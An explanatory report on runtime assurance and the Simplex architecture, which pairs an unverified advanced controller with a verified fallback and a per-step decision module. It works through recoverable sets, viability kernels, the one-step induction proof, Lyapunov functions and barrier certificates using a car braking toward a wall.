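# The Simplex architecture and verified fallback controllers

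## The problem of proving safety without a time limit

Runtime assurance is a method in control engineering for keeping a machine safe while unverified software operates it. Verifying a controller means establishing that it meets its stated requirements, in this case that it never brings the machine into a dangerous condition. Engineers pair the unverified controller with a much simpler one designed to bring the machine to safety, and a check that runs many times a second determines which one acts. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Such designs are needed because a machine that runs for years has to stay safe throughout, while the methods that predict what a complicated controller will do usually reach only seconds ahead.

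### A car and a wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), illustrates the problem with a car driving straight towards a wall. The car is the plant, the physical system being controlled. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, in this case the gap to the wall, d, in metres, and the speed, v, in metres per second. The control input, or command, is whatever the controller can set directly, here the car's acceleration, u. Suppose that the car can gain at most 3 metres per second of speed each second, and that full braking reduces its speed by 8 metres per second each second. The disturbance, w, is every influence on the car that the controller does not choose, such as a slope, a gust of wind or a worn brake pad.

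Digital controllers work in steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the state at the next step follows (to a close approximation) from the present one:

next gap = d − 0.1 × v

next speed = v + 0.1 × (u + w)

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) represents the next state of any plant as f(x, u, w), where x is the present state, u is the command and w is the disturbance.

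The safe set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. The car must not touch the wall, so every state with a positive gap is in the safe set, whatever the speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but is certain to crash. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes v² / (2 × 8) metres, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) needs 25 metres. If the gap is only 20 metres at that speed, the car is still in the safe set, but no command can prevent a crash. This is called an inevitable collision state.

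The horizon is how far into the future a prediction or a proof reaches. A proof that the car will not hit the wall in the next five seconds has a horizon of five seconds and does not rule out a crash in the sixth. The passengers want a proof with no horizon, which shows that the car will stay inside the safe set at every later moment.

### Why looking further ahead stops working

Calculating a car's future positions from its controller's commands cannot prove that it will never hit a wall, because the uncertainty grows with time. Suppose every command is known in advance and the only unknown is a disturbance of at most 0.3 metres per second squared, roughly the pull of a 3 per cent slope. Over t seconds, this can shift the car's position by up to half of 0.3 × t², which is 15 centimetres after one second, 15 metres after ten seconds and 540 metres after a minute. Eventually, the range of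 predicted outcomes includes both stopping short of the wall and hitting it.

A good controller would measure the drift and correct it. But to rely on that correction, an analyst has to know how the controller responds in every state the car might be in, and for an unverified controller this is unknown. An analyst who assumes only that the commands respect the car's physical limits gets a much wider band of possible positions. A car that starts at 20 metres per second could, four seconds later, have stopped after 25 metres or travelled 104 metres.

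Testing cannot prove that a neural network controller will stay safe indefinitely, because the controller takes in a continuous range of inputs and any test programme samples only a few of them. The standards are also strict. Hobbs and colleagues cite civil aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to stay in the air for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

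Analysts therefore calculate with whole sets of states. They take every state in which the plant might start, work out which states it might occupy one step later, and repeat to get the reachable set. Computing this set exactly is intractable for a nonlinear plant under a neural network, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so the software computes a somewhat larger set that certainly contains it. This is sound, because if the larger set avoids the wall, so does the car. But each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set and enlarges it again. For example, if a program stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the true set turns as the plant moves, the box includes corners that the plant can never reach, and the next step starts from those corners too. This is called the wrapping effect, and according to *Automated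 Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) it becomes more pronounced with a neural network in the loop.

The growth can be abrupt. In a worked example in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the margin of error around the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) reports measurements on a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. At five times the original horizon, the computed set was typically 18.6 times the volume that simulated flights filled, and splitting the sets into smaller pieces reduced this ratio to 6.2. Both ratios are inexact because the simulated flights underestimate the true volume, which raises the ratios, and the comparison leaves out runs in which the computed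 set became infinitely large, which lowers them.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares its own verification tool with five others on twelve standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The new tool handled ten, more than any other tool, and on one problem it finished in 79 seconds where an older solver took four and a half hours. No tool handled the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem, and the paper still calls scalability the central obstacle. The networks in such work are small. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses a quadrotor controller with two layers of 32 neurons over ten steps, or one second of flight. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons and describes direct verification of motion planners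 with millions of neurons as intractable.

Faster computers and better algorithms will extend these limits, but a proof that covers fifty steps does not show that the fifty-first is safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on a certified drug-dosing system, treats the finite horizon as a fundamental limit of verifiers that step a network and its plant forward together, because the approximation errors compound. It also describes VerSAILLE, a method that gives a neural network a safety guarantee without a time limit. VerSAILLE starts with a rule, already proven safe for all time, about which commands are permissible in which states, and then shows that the network's commands always satisfy it. Because the rule's proof has no time limit, no one has to predict the network's behaviour over a long flight, but someone still has to analyse the network for every input it might receive.

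### A question for every step

Runtime assurance also gives up that analysis. It uses an unverified high-performance controller, called the advanced controller, which may be a neural network, an optimisation program or a person. A simpler fallback controller can take over from it. Before each command reaches the plant, a decision module checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the advanced controller acts once more. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback acts immediately.

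Suppose the car's fallback is full braking and, for now, that there is no disturbance. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, when the advanced controller commands full acceleration. One step later the gap would be 28 metres and the speed 20.3 metres per second. Full braking from there takes 25.8 metres, so the decision module allows the command. If the car were instead 26 metres from the wall, the same command would leave it with a gap of 24 metres one step later, and it would need 25.8 to stop. The decision module therefore rejects the command and the car brakes at once, stopping in 25 of the 26 metres available.

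Checking only that the next state is safe would have allowed the second command, because a car 24 metres from a wall is still in the safe set. Mehmood and colleagues explain that this check is not enough for a decision module in general, because physical systems have inertia and it may be too late to act once the system reaches that state.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the advanced controller commands acceleration or on what it would do ten seconds later, because each check lets it act for only a tenth of a second. The rest of the prediction covers full braking, which takes about two and a half seconds and leaves the car at rest, where it can stay indefinitely. Uncertainty grows during those seconds as it did before, but a disturbance of 0.3 metres per second squared now adds only about a metre to the stopping distance, which an engineer can cover with a margin. Repeating the check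 at every step extends the protection indefinitely by induction, provided the fallback ends in a state where the car can safely remain.

The change can also be seen as a reversal in the direction of computation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes between sets computed forwards from a worst-case start and sets computed backwards from a target. A forward set helps to verify one system from one set of starting states, but a decision module needs a backward set, which identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed.

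The advanced controller is needed because a fallback can keep a system safe without completing its task. A car that only brakes, for example, never reaches its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in roles as fundamental to the approach: the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, so it can be simple enough to verify. Where a simple controller can do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance because it adds cost, complexity and more parts that can fail.

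The safety proof no longer depends on the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. This matters a good deal for software that keeps learning in the field, because a proof about last week's version would be out of date. Safety now depends entirely on the fallback and the model of the plant. If the brakes deliver 6 where the calculation assumed 8, the car in the example hits the wall.

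### Where engineers use it, and what they call it

The advanced controller can be a human pilot. In the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the pilot's flying. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Their tutorial also lists uses in spacecraft collision avoidance, robot arms, walking robots and road vehicles. For automated cars, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews supervisors that end a trip when it becomes infeasible by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable condition such as a standstill.

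Learned controllers are the newest application, and the one where direct verification helps least. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studies a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In two cases the network alone took the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft stayed safe with a detector for images likely to mislead the network and a fallback that slowed it whenever the detector fired. The extra computation cut the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles a second. The detector is itself trained, so this is a looser use of the idea than the car with its known braking distance.

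Research groups have reinvented the scheme many times, and the names vary accordingly.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The high-performance controller that nobody has verified | Primary, high-performance, complex, nominal or unverified controller |
| Fallback controller | The simpler controller that takes over | Backup, baseline, safety, high-assurance, recovery or reversionary controller |
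| Decision module | The component that checks each step and decides which controller acts | Safety monitor, runtime monitor, decision logic |
| Safe set | The states that break no safety rule at this moment | Constraint set, allowable set, admissible states |

Two of these names are ambiguous. "Baseline controller" usually means the fallback, as in Mehmood and colleagues, but Hobbs and colleagues found that the literature also uses it for the unverified controller. In Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial, "safe set" has a narrower meaning than in the table. It is the part of the constraint set in which a particular controller can keep the system forever. By that definition, the car two feet from the wall is outside the safe set, although it has not hit anything yet.

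## Recoverable states and the one-step argument

Suppose the engineers of the car in the previous section count on only 6 metres per second squared of braking, instead of 8. Stopping from 20 metres per second then takes 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. A car travelling at that speed 25 metres from the wall is still in the safe set, but even under full braking it hits the wall 1.7 seconds later, at 10 metres per second.

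The check has to keep the car out of such states for as long as it drives. The proof that it does is a short induction, which needs more precise terms than "safe" and "unsafe".

### Which sets a controller can hold

Engineers usually define the safe set with inequalities. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, so a state is in the set if the distance between them, minus 30, is not negative. A wingman 31 metres from the leader satisfies this inequality but may be closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision.

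A forward invariant set is one that the system never leaves under a given controller. Blanchini (1999), in *Set invariance in control*, surveys the uses of such sets in control theory under another common name, positively invariant sets. For a car under full braking, the set of all parked states in front of the wall is forward invariant, because a parked car stays where it is. So is a much larger set, which contains every state in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, v² / 12. Call the difference between the two the spare distance:

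spare distance = d − v² / 12

While the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so the spare distance stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts braking with 5 metres to spare stops 5 metres from the wall.

A set can consist entirely of harmless states without being forward invariant. One example is the set of states in which the gap is at least 50 metres and the speed is at most 20 metres per second. The car can stop in time from any of them. But if it starts braking exactly 50 metres from the wall, it leaves the set a moment later because the gap has dropped below 50 metres, although it is in no danger.

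The recoverable set of a fallback controller contains the states from which that fallback keeps the system in the safe set forever, so it depends on the fallback. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the recoverable set takes the physical system's inertia into account, while the safe set (their "admissible states") does not. The recoverable set is forward invariant under its own fallback. If the fallback keeps the system safe forever from the present state, it also does so from the next one, because the future of the next state is part of the future of the present one.

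A set is controlled invariant if at least one controller within the plant's physical limits can make it forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays there forever (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies forward invariance to a system that already has its controller and controlled invariance to a system whose commands nobody has yet specified.

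The largest controlled invariant set inside the safe set is called the viability kernel. The name comes from viability theory, which studies how systems can stay within constraints. Aubin (1988), in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*, proves that the kernel exists under fairly general conditions. For the car, a state inside the safe set but outside the viability kernel is an inevitable collision state.

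The choice of fallback determines how much of the viability kernel is recoverable. Suppose the engineers choose a fallback that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, to avoid throwing the passengers forward. It needs 50 metres to stop the car from 20 metres per second. A car 40 metres from the wall at that speed is outside this fallback's recoverable set, although full braking would still stop it in time.

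| Set | What it contains | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | States that break no rule at this moment | Any positive gap |
| Viability kernel | States from which some allowed controller can keep the car safe forever | More than 33.3 m |
| Recoverable set of full braking | States from which braking at 6 m/s² keeps the car safe forever | More than 33.3 m |
| Recoverable set of gentle braking | States from which braking at 4 m/s² keeps the car safe forever | More than 50 m |

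Full braking recovers the whole viability kernel here only because the model has a single straight road. If steering were also possible, the kernel would grow to include states from which the car could swerve around the wall, but the recoverable set of a fallback that only brakes would stay the same.

The viability kernel would leave the advanced controller the most room, but engineers can rarely compute it, even though it is not difficult to define. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, shows that for a plant that moves in steps, a set is controlled invariant exactly when every state in it has at least one command that leads to another state in it. This suggests computing the kernel by starting with the safe set, deleting every state from which all commands lead outside the set, and repeating with what is left until there is nothing more to delete.

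After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the car can stay off the wall for n more steps. At 20 metres per second and ten steps a second, the first round deletes gaps of up to 2 metres, and ten rounds delete gaps of up to 17. The lost state from the start of this section, 25 metres from the wall, is deleted in the seventeenth round. After 34 rounds, every gap of up to 33.3 metres has been deleted, and further rounds change nothing at this speed. *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control* (Bertsekas, 1972) studies this limit in general, examining the conditions under which feedback can hold an uncertain system in a region for all time and how the n-step region behaves as n tends to infinity.

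The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, it has 10,000 points for the car, whose state has two variables, and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor, whose state usually has twelve. Aubin puts the practical limit at four or five variables, so designers usually settle for the recoverable set of one particular fallback.

### The induction

The safety argument has three premises.

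1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The decision module passes the advanced controller's command to the plant only if the next state would be recoverable.
3. Otherwise the fallback acts, and whenever it acts in a recoverable state, the next state is recoverable too.

It follows that the system never leaves the safe set. Suppose the present state is recoverable. If the decision module passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is recoverable because the module has checked it. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is recoverable because the recoverable set is forward invariant under the fallback. The system started in a recoverable state, so by induction every later state is recoverable, and every recoverable state is in the safe set.

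The premises include no assumption about the advanced controller and no limit on how often control switches between the two controllers.

The proof uses the present state's recoverability only when the fallback acts. If a command passes the check, the next state is recoverable whether or not the present one was. Each check therefore ensures that the fallback will still work if the decision module switches to it at the next step.

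Suppose the car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration, 3 metres per second squared, for one step of a tenth of a second. During the step the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres. (The simpler update rule in the previous section left out the last 1.5 centimetres.) Its speed rises to 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 20.3² / 12 = 34.34 metres to stop. The decision module can pass the command only if the gap is more than 2.015 + 34.34, or about 36.4 metres.

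At this speed, one step of full acceleration reduces the spare distance by 3.0 metres, one step of coasting reduces it by 2.0, and one step of full braking leaves it unchanged. The decision module only has to confirm that the car has enough spare distance for the next step. Suppose the advanced controller keeps commanding full acceleration from a gap of 42 metres.

| Time | Gap now | Speed now | Gap one step later | Stopping distance one step later | Decision |
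|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 42.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 34.3 m | Pass |
| 0.1 s | 40.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 37.9 m | 35.4 m | Pass |
| 0.2 s | 37.9 m | 20.6 m/s | 35.9 m | 36.4 m | Fallback brakes |

The fallback takes over with 37.9 metres of road left and needs 35.4 to stop the car. If the fallback keeps control, the car stops about 2.6 metres from the wall.

Aubin states the same idea more generally. His viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one possible future stays within the constraints, and his invariance kernel is the set from which every possible future does. For the car, with all its commands available, the invariance kernel is empty, because from any starting distance some sequence of commands drives it into the wall.

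Aubin then defines the regulation map, a rule that allows, in each state of the viability kernel, only the commands whose next state is also in the kernel. For discrete-time plants, he proves that every trajectory this rule permits stays in the kernel. He also proves that a stricter rule keeps the plant in the kernel as long as it always leaves some command, and that no looser rule does. A decision module applies such a rule with the recoverable set of one fallback in place of the kernel. It can then let an unverified controller choose freely among the remaining commands.

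### Disturbances, sensors and other machines

The calculation so far assumes that the car ends up exactly where the model predicts. Suppose instead that a slope or a gust can change its acceleration by up to 0.3 metres per second squared in either direction. A state now counts as recoverable only if the fallback keeps the system safe forever under every disturbance within that bound, and the decision module passes a command only if every next state that such a disturbance could produce is recoverable. With these two changes, the same induction proves safety for all time. Hobbs and colleagues call a set that the system never leaves under any such disturbance robustly forward invariant.

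According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a system can satisfy its constraints for all time under bounded disturbances if and only if its state lies in a robust controlled invariant set. Any design that guarantees permanent safety therefore has such a set, even if its engineers never computed it.

For the car, the worst disturbance is a constant push towards the wall, because a stronger push always leaves the car both closer and faster. Braking then slows it at only 5.7 metres per second squared. One step of full acceleration brings it 2.02 metres closer and raises its speed to 20.33 metres per second, from which it needs 36.3 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to require a gap of 38.3 metres, about 1.9 more than before. Few plants have such an obvious worst case, so for most the module has to work with the whole set of states that the plant might reach.

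The drift calculated in the previous section, up to 540 metres in a minute, does not build up here because the car measures its state again before every check.

The measurements also have errors. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971), an early paper on the problem, included disturbances in the observations as well as in the inputs. If the car's sensors may be wrong by half a metre in the gap and 0.2 metres per second in the speed, the decision module has to assume that the car is that much closer and faster than measured. On a level road, it should then allow full acceleration at a measured 20 metres per second only if the measured gap is more than 37.6 metres, instead of 36.4.

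Other machines raise the same difficulty, because their next actions are unknown to the decision module. Mehmood and colleagues address this in their 2020 paper on groups of robots, where each robot has its own fallback and decision module. The rule that keeps two robots apart depends on the commands of both, so the paper splits it into two halves, one for each robot, and the pair stay apart if each obeys its own half. The decision module assumes that all the robots involved will execute the most dangerous command available to them during the next step. The safety proof covers the same two cases as the induction above, but the fallback case is longer, because a robot under its fallback may have neighbours under their advanced controllers.

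### Checks that test the wrong thing

The proof depends on what the decision module tests. Suppose it tests only whether the next state is in the safe set, which for the car means that the gap to the wall will still be positive at the next step. The car starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration throughout. The module passes every command for two and a half seconds. When it rejects one, the car is 0.6 metres from the wall, travelling at 27.5 metres per second, and needs 63 metres to stop.

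The induction fails here at its third premise, because braking does not keep the car inside the safe set. The fallback can start in a safe state and still hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues note that there is generally no allowed controller that makes the whole safe set forward invariant. The exceptions are plants with negligible inertia. If the car could stop instantly, every safe state would be recoverable and this simpler check would be enough.

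Testing whether the present state is recoverable, instead of the next one, leads to a less obvious failure. At 20 metres per second and 34 metres from the wall, the car is in a recoverable state because it needs 33.3 metres to stop. A module that checks only this state passes the command to accelerate. One step later the gap is 32.0 metres and the stopping distance is 34.3. The state is no longer recoverable, so the module calls the fallback, which brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at 5.3 metres per second. This time the second premise is missing, because nothing guaranteed that the state after the command would be recoverable.

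Engineers can still test the present state if they add a margin. Mehmood and colleagues' 2020 design shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control period, and the fallback takes over as soon as the present state lies outside the smaller set. For the car at 20 metres per second, the margin is 3.0 metres, so the required gap is 36.4 metres whatever the advanced controller commands. The module therefore does not need to see the command, but it sometimes intervenes needlessly. With a gap of 36 metres, the fallback brakes even though the car could safely coast for one more step, which needs a gap of only 35.3 metres.

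### The endless horizon in the fallback's proof

The one-step check still requires reasoning about the whole future. The third premise, that the fallback always leads from one recoverable state to another, is a claim about every later moment, and someone has to prove it. But the proof concerns a controller that its designers chose for its simplicity, and they can complete it before the machine runs.

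Simulation alone cannot provide the proof because, as Aubin observes, a computer calculates only finitely many steps. For example, a car braking fully from 20 metres per second might cover 33 metres in three seconds, so a gap of 33.1 metres would pass a check that simulated only those three seconds. But the car would still be moving at 2 metres per second, and it would hit the wall about a twentieth of a second later.

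For a simple fallback, engineers can often prove invariance from a condition that concerns a single moment. The constant spare distance is an example. It describes how two quantities change at any one instant of braking, and it settles where the car will stop from any starting point. Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues cite, gives the general condition for plants that move continuously. Describe the set by a function that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. If, at every point of the boundary, the controller moves the system so that the function does not decrease, the system can never cross out of the set. (The theorem also requires the functions involved to be smooth enough.)

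The induction covers only the moments when the decision module acts, so applying it to continuous motion needs some care. The car only moves forward, so if the gap is positive at the end of a step, it was positive throughout. But a robot arm could touch an obstacle and withdraw between two checks.

Careless discretisation can also change which sets are invariant. Aubin's example is the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth in which the population x grows at the rate r × x × (1 − x). In continuous time, a population between 0 and 1 stays there for every positive r. The usual discrete version replaces x with r × x × (1 − x) at each step. With r = 5, every starting value between about 0.28 and 0.72 leaves the interval from 0 to 1 on the first step, and the values that never leave form a scattered set that contains no interval. A discretisation that approximates the equation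 properly keeps the interval from 0 to 1 invariant.

When there is no convenient formula for the recoverable set, engineers can combine a finite simulation with a small set they have already proved invariant. The fallback steers the system into this backup set and keeps it there. If simulated braking keeps the car off the wall and ends with the car parked, the simulation can stop there, because a parked car stays parked. Singletary and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aircraft. If the fallback keeps the aircraft within its limits for a fixed time and brings it into the backup set by the end, the aircraft can remain within its limits for all time. The backup set can be small, and van Wijk and colleagues note that finding a small controlled invariant set is usually much easier than verifying that the whole safe set is controlled invariant.

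The backup set can consist of states in which the vehicle is still moving. Hobbs and colleagues list circles in which a fixed-wing aircraft can loiter, and closed orbits that a spacecraft can follow around another spacecraft with its thrusters off. If such an orbit keeps the two at least the minimum distance apart, the spacecraft can stay on it without using fuel.

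## The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s with factory maintenance in mind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that found a way to raise a product's yield and quality and proved it in a pilot plant. The method required only a small change to the control programs, but the factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

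The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and act on the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a bug in the program, which every copy shares. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

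In Simplex, the two versions of a controller can produce different outputs. Sha and colleagues require only that both satisfy the same safety requirements, a relation they call analytic redundancy. Their example is an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive. Because a difference in outputs doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, the system monitors the plant and removes a controller that drives it out of bounds. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Members of the audience could rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues,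 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) turned the design into a general argument about software budgets. Foo's slides of the same title describe the argument's model, in which the probability that a program works is e^(−C/E). C is the program's complexity, meaning how hard it is to verify, and E is the effort spent on it. Ten units of effort on a program of complexity 1 give a reliability of 0.90. If the same team splits into three groups that write separate versions and take a majority vote, each version's reliability is only 0.74 and the vote's is 0.83, even if the versions fail independently. Voting is more reliable only with a large budget, such as 30 units of effort, where it reaches 0.975 against 0.967 for a single program.

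The exponential formula is an assumption, so these figures are illustrations, not measurements. Under this model, a program a tenth as complex reaches the same reliability with a tenth of the effort, which is a reason to put the critical requirement in a small program and leave everything else to a large one. Sha's example is sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They can run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order and fixes the order if it is not.

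### What each part must be trusted to do

The advanced controller can go unverified only if it cannot bypass the decision module. In Sha and colleagues' design, the upgradeable programs can communicate only with one another and with a trusted safety unit, which handles all communication with the plant. Each subsystem normally runs in its own region of memory, so a faulty program cannot overwrite another program's memory. The safety unit can also take priority on the processor, so a program stuck in a loop cannot take the computing time that the fallback needs. This isolation lets the decision module treat a late, missing or meaningless command like any other bad command and switch to the fallback.

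Sha's recipe for a fallback that engineers can verify, in Foo's account, is to give up performance for simplicity at every level, with classical control methods, a minimal operating system and well-established fault-tolerant hardware. The advanced controller can use neural networks and commercial operating systems. (Some later designs accept an unverified fallback and check its plan while the system runs.)

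The decision module must catch every unrecoverable command in time, but it may also reject harmless ones, which reduces performance but not safety. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues require the switching condition to hold whenever the next state would be unrecoverable, but let designers make it hold more often. Engineers can therefore replace a difficult exact calculation with a rough one, provided it errs towards caution.

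In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues assume that the decision module sees each command and that the command then stays constant until the next check. Their proof uses no other facts about the advanced controller.

Both controllers still depend on the same plant and, in many designs, the same hardware. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant moves, so the original fallback may no longer work.

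### Deriving the switching condition

The car in the previous sections had a formula for its stopping distance. Most plants have no comparable formula, so engineers need other ways to find a recoverable set and to check whether the plant will stay in it for one control period. They can do most of this work before the system runs.

For example, a cart on a track might have to stay within 1 metre of the centre and never exceed 1 metre per second. Its state is its position x and velocity v, and the safe set is a square when plotted on those two axes. The fallback accelerates the cart at −x − v, so it behaves like a spring that pulls the cart towards the centre and a damper that slows it.

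**Ellipsoids.** The earliest method looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that never increases under the fallback. For the cart, x² + v² works. Under the fallback it changes at the rate

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²

which is never positive. So if x² + v² starts at 1 or less, it stays there. This condition describes a disc of radius 1, which fits exactly inside the square. Every state in the disc is recoverable, and the decision module can pass any command that keeps the next state inside it.

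With more variables, the disc becomes an ellipsoid. The plant under its fallback controller is dx/dt = Ax, where x is now the list of all state variables and A is a matrix. The candidate function is xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, so the function is positive everywhere except at the target. It decreases if AᵀP + PA is negative definite, meaning that xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x < 0 for every nonzero x. The ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 must also lie inside all the constraints. Both conditions can be written as linear matrix inequalities in the inverse of P, which can be solved efficiently. The solver returns the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them.

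Yang and colleagues describe this method as efficient but limited to linear plants with linear fallbacks. It also excludes some recoverable states. For example, if the cart is 0.9 metres to the right of the centre and moving back at 0.9 metres per second, the fallback would bring it in safely, overshooting the centre by only 0.27 metres. But 0.9² + 0.9² is 1.62, so the state is outside the disc, and a decision module that relied on the disc would not let the advanced controller enter it. A cart in the same place moving outwards at the same speed is unrecoverable, and because the disc is symmetric, it cannot exclude that state without also excluding the recoverable one.

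Where engineers have no precise model, as in much chemical processing, Sha suggests finding the recovery region by experiment. This makes Simplex usable in more plants, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the tests.

A second method, **reachability analysis**, computes sets of states, as in the forward calculations at the start of this report. It first finds every state from which the plant, under its fallback, could ever become unsafe, and treats the rest as recoverable. It then finds every state from which some action by the advanced controller could take the plant out of the recoverable set within one control period. These are the switching states. Engineers can divide the state space into cells and store the result for each, so that the decision module only has to look it up at run time.

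This method can handle nonlinear plants and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a pump turning on and off. But Yang and colleagues find that most of the difficulty is in the first stage, which has no time limit. The growing approximation errors described earlier may keep this stage from ever settling, and even if it settles, it may classify many recoverable states as unrecoverable. The second stage covers only a fraction of a second and is much easier.

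**Barrier certificates.** Yang and colleagues therefore keep reachability for the single control period and replace the first stage. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B is positive in every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative in every state where the fallback may start.
3. B never increases while the fallback acts.

If B starts at or below zero, it can never become positive, so the plant can never become unsafe. For the cart, x² + v² − 1 is a barrier certificate. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier certificate does not require the plant to settle anywhere. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a water tank that runs dry at level 0 and overflows at level 11. The fallback keeps filling and draining the tank, so there is no resting level for a Lyapunov function to measure distance from.

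The certificate is assumed to be a polynomial, and software searches for its coefficients. Each property requires that some polynomial is never negative, which is hard to verify directly, so the software tries to write that polynomial as a sum of squares. The search took 1.1 seconds for the tank and gave a recoverable range from 0.04 to 10.97. If the advanced controller raises the level by 4 units a second and the decision module checks twice a second, the level rises 2 units between checks, so the module passes the command up to a level of 8.97.

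The solver uses rounded arithmetic and sometimes returns a wrong answer, so Yang and colleagues use a second program, Z3, to search for a state that breaks one of the properties. This check took 0.2 seconds for the tank. In their other example, a car that must stop at a sign, they got a usable certificate only after treating the sign as 1.3 units closer than it really was, which leaves the advanced controller that much less road to use. The tank has one continuous variable and the car has two, but Yang and colleagues cite work that applied the same kind of optimisation to an industrial system with ten.

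Their decision module still calculates a reachable set in every period. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) replaces that calculation with a formula from the Taylor expansion of the barrier certificate. The formula predicts the certificate's value a short time ahead from its present value and rates of change. The design is called Barrier-based Simplex.

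A simple version for the cart shows how this works. Suppose that the advanced controller may command any acceleration u between −2 and 2, and that each command lasts a tenth of a second. B starts at x² + v² − 1 and initially changes at the rate 2v(x + u). Its second derivative is 2v² + 2xu + 2u², which stays below 16 during any step that starts in the disc. At the end of the step, therefore, B is at most

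x² + v² − 1 + 0.1 × 2v(x + u) + ½ × 0.1² × 16

and the decision module passes the command if this is zero or less. For a cart at x = 0.5 and v = 0.5 with a command of 2, the formula gives −0.17, so the command passes. The true value at the end of the step is −0.20. The error is on the cautious side, and the whole check takes a few multiplications. It also covers the moments between checks, because the bound curves upwards over time and so is greatest at one end of the step.

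| Method | How it finds the recoverable set | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function and linear matrix inequalities | Fits the largest ellipsoid inside the constraints | Needs a linear plant and fallback, and omits some recoverable states |
| Reachability analysis | Follows sets of states under the fallback with no time limit | Cost grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the calculation may not settle |
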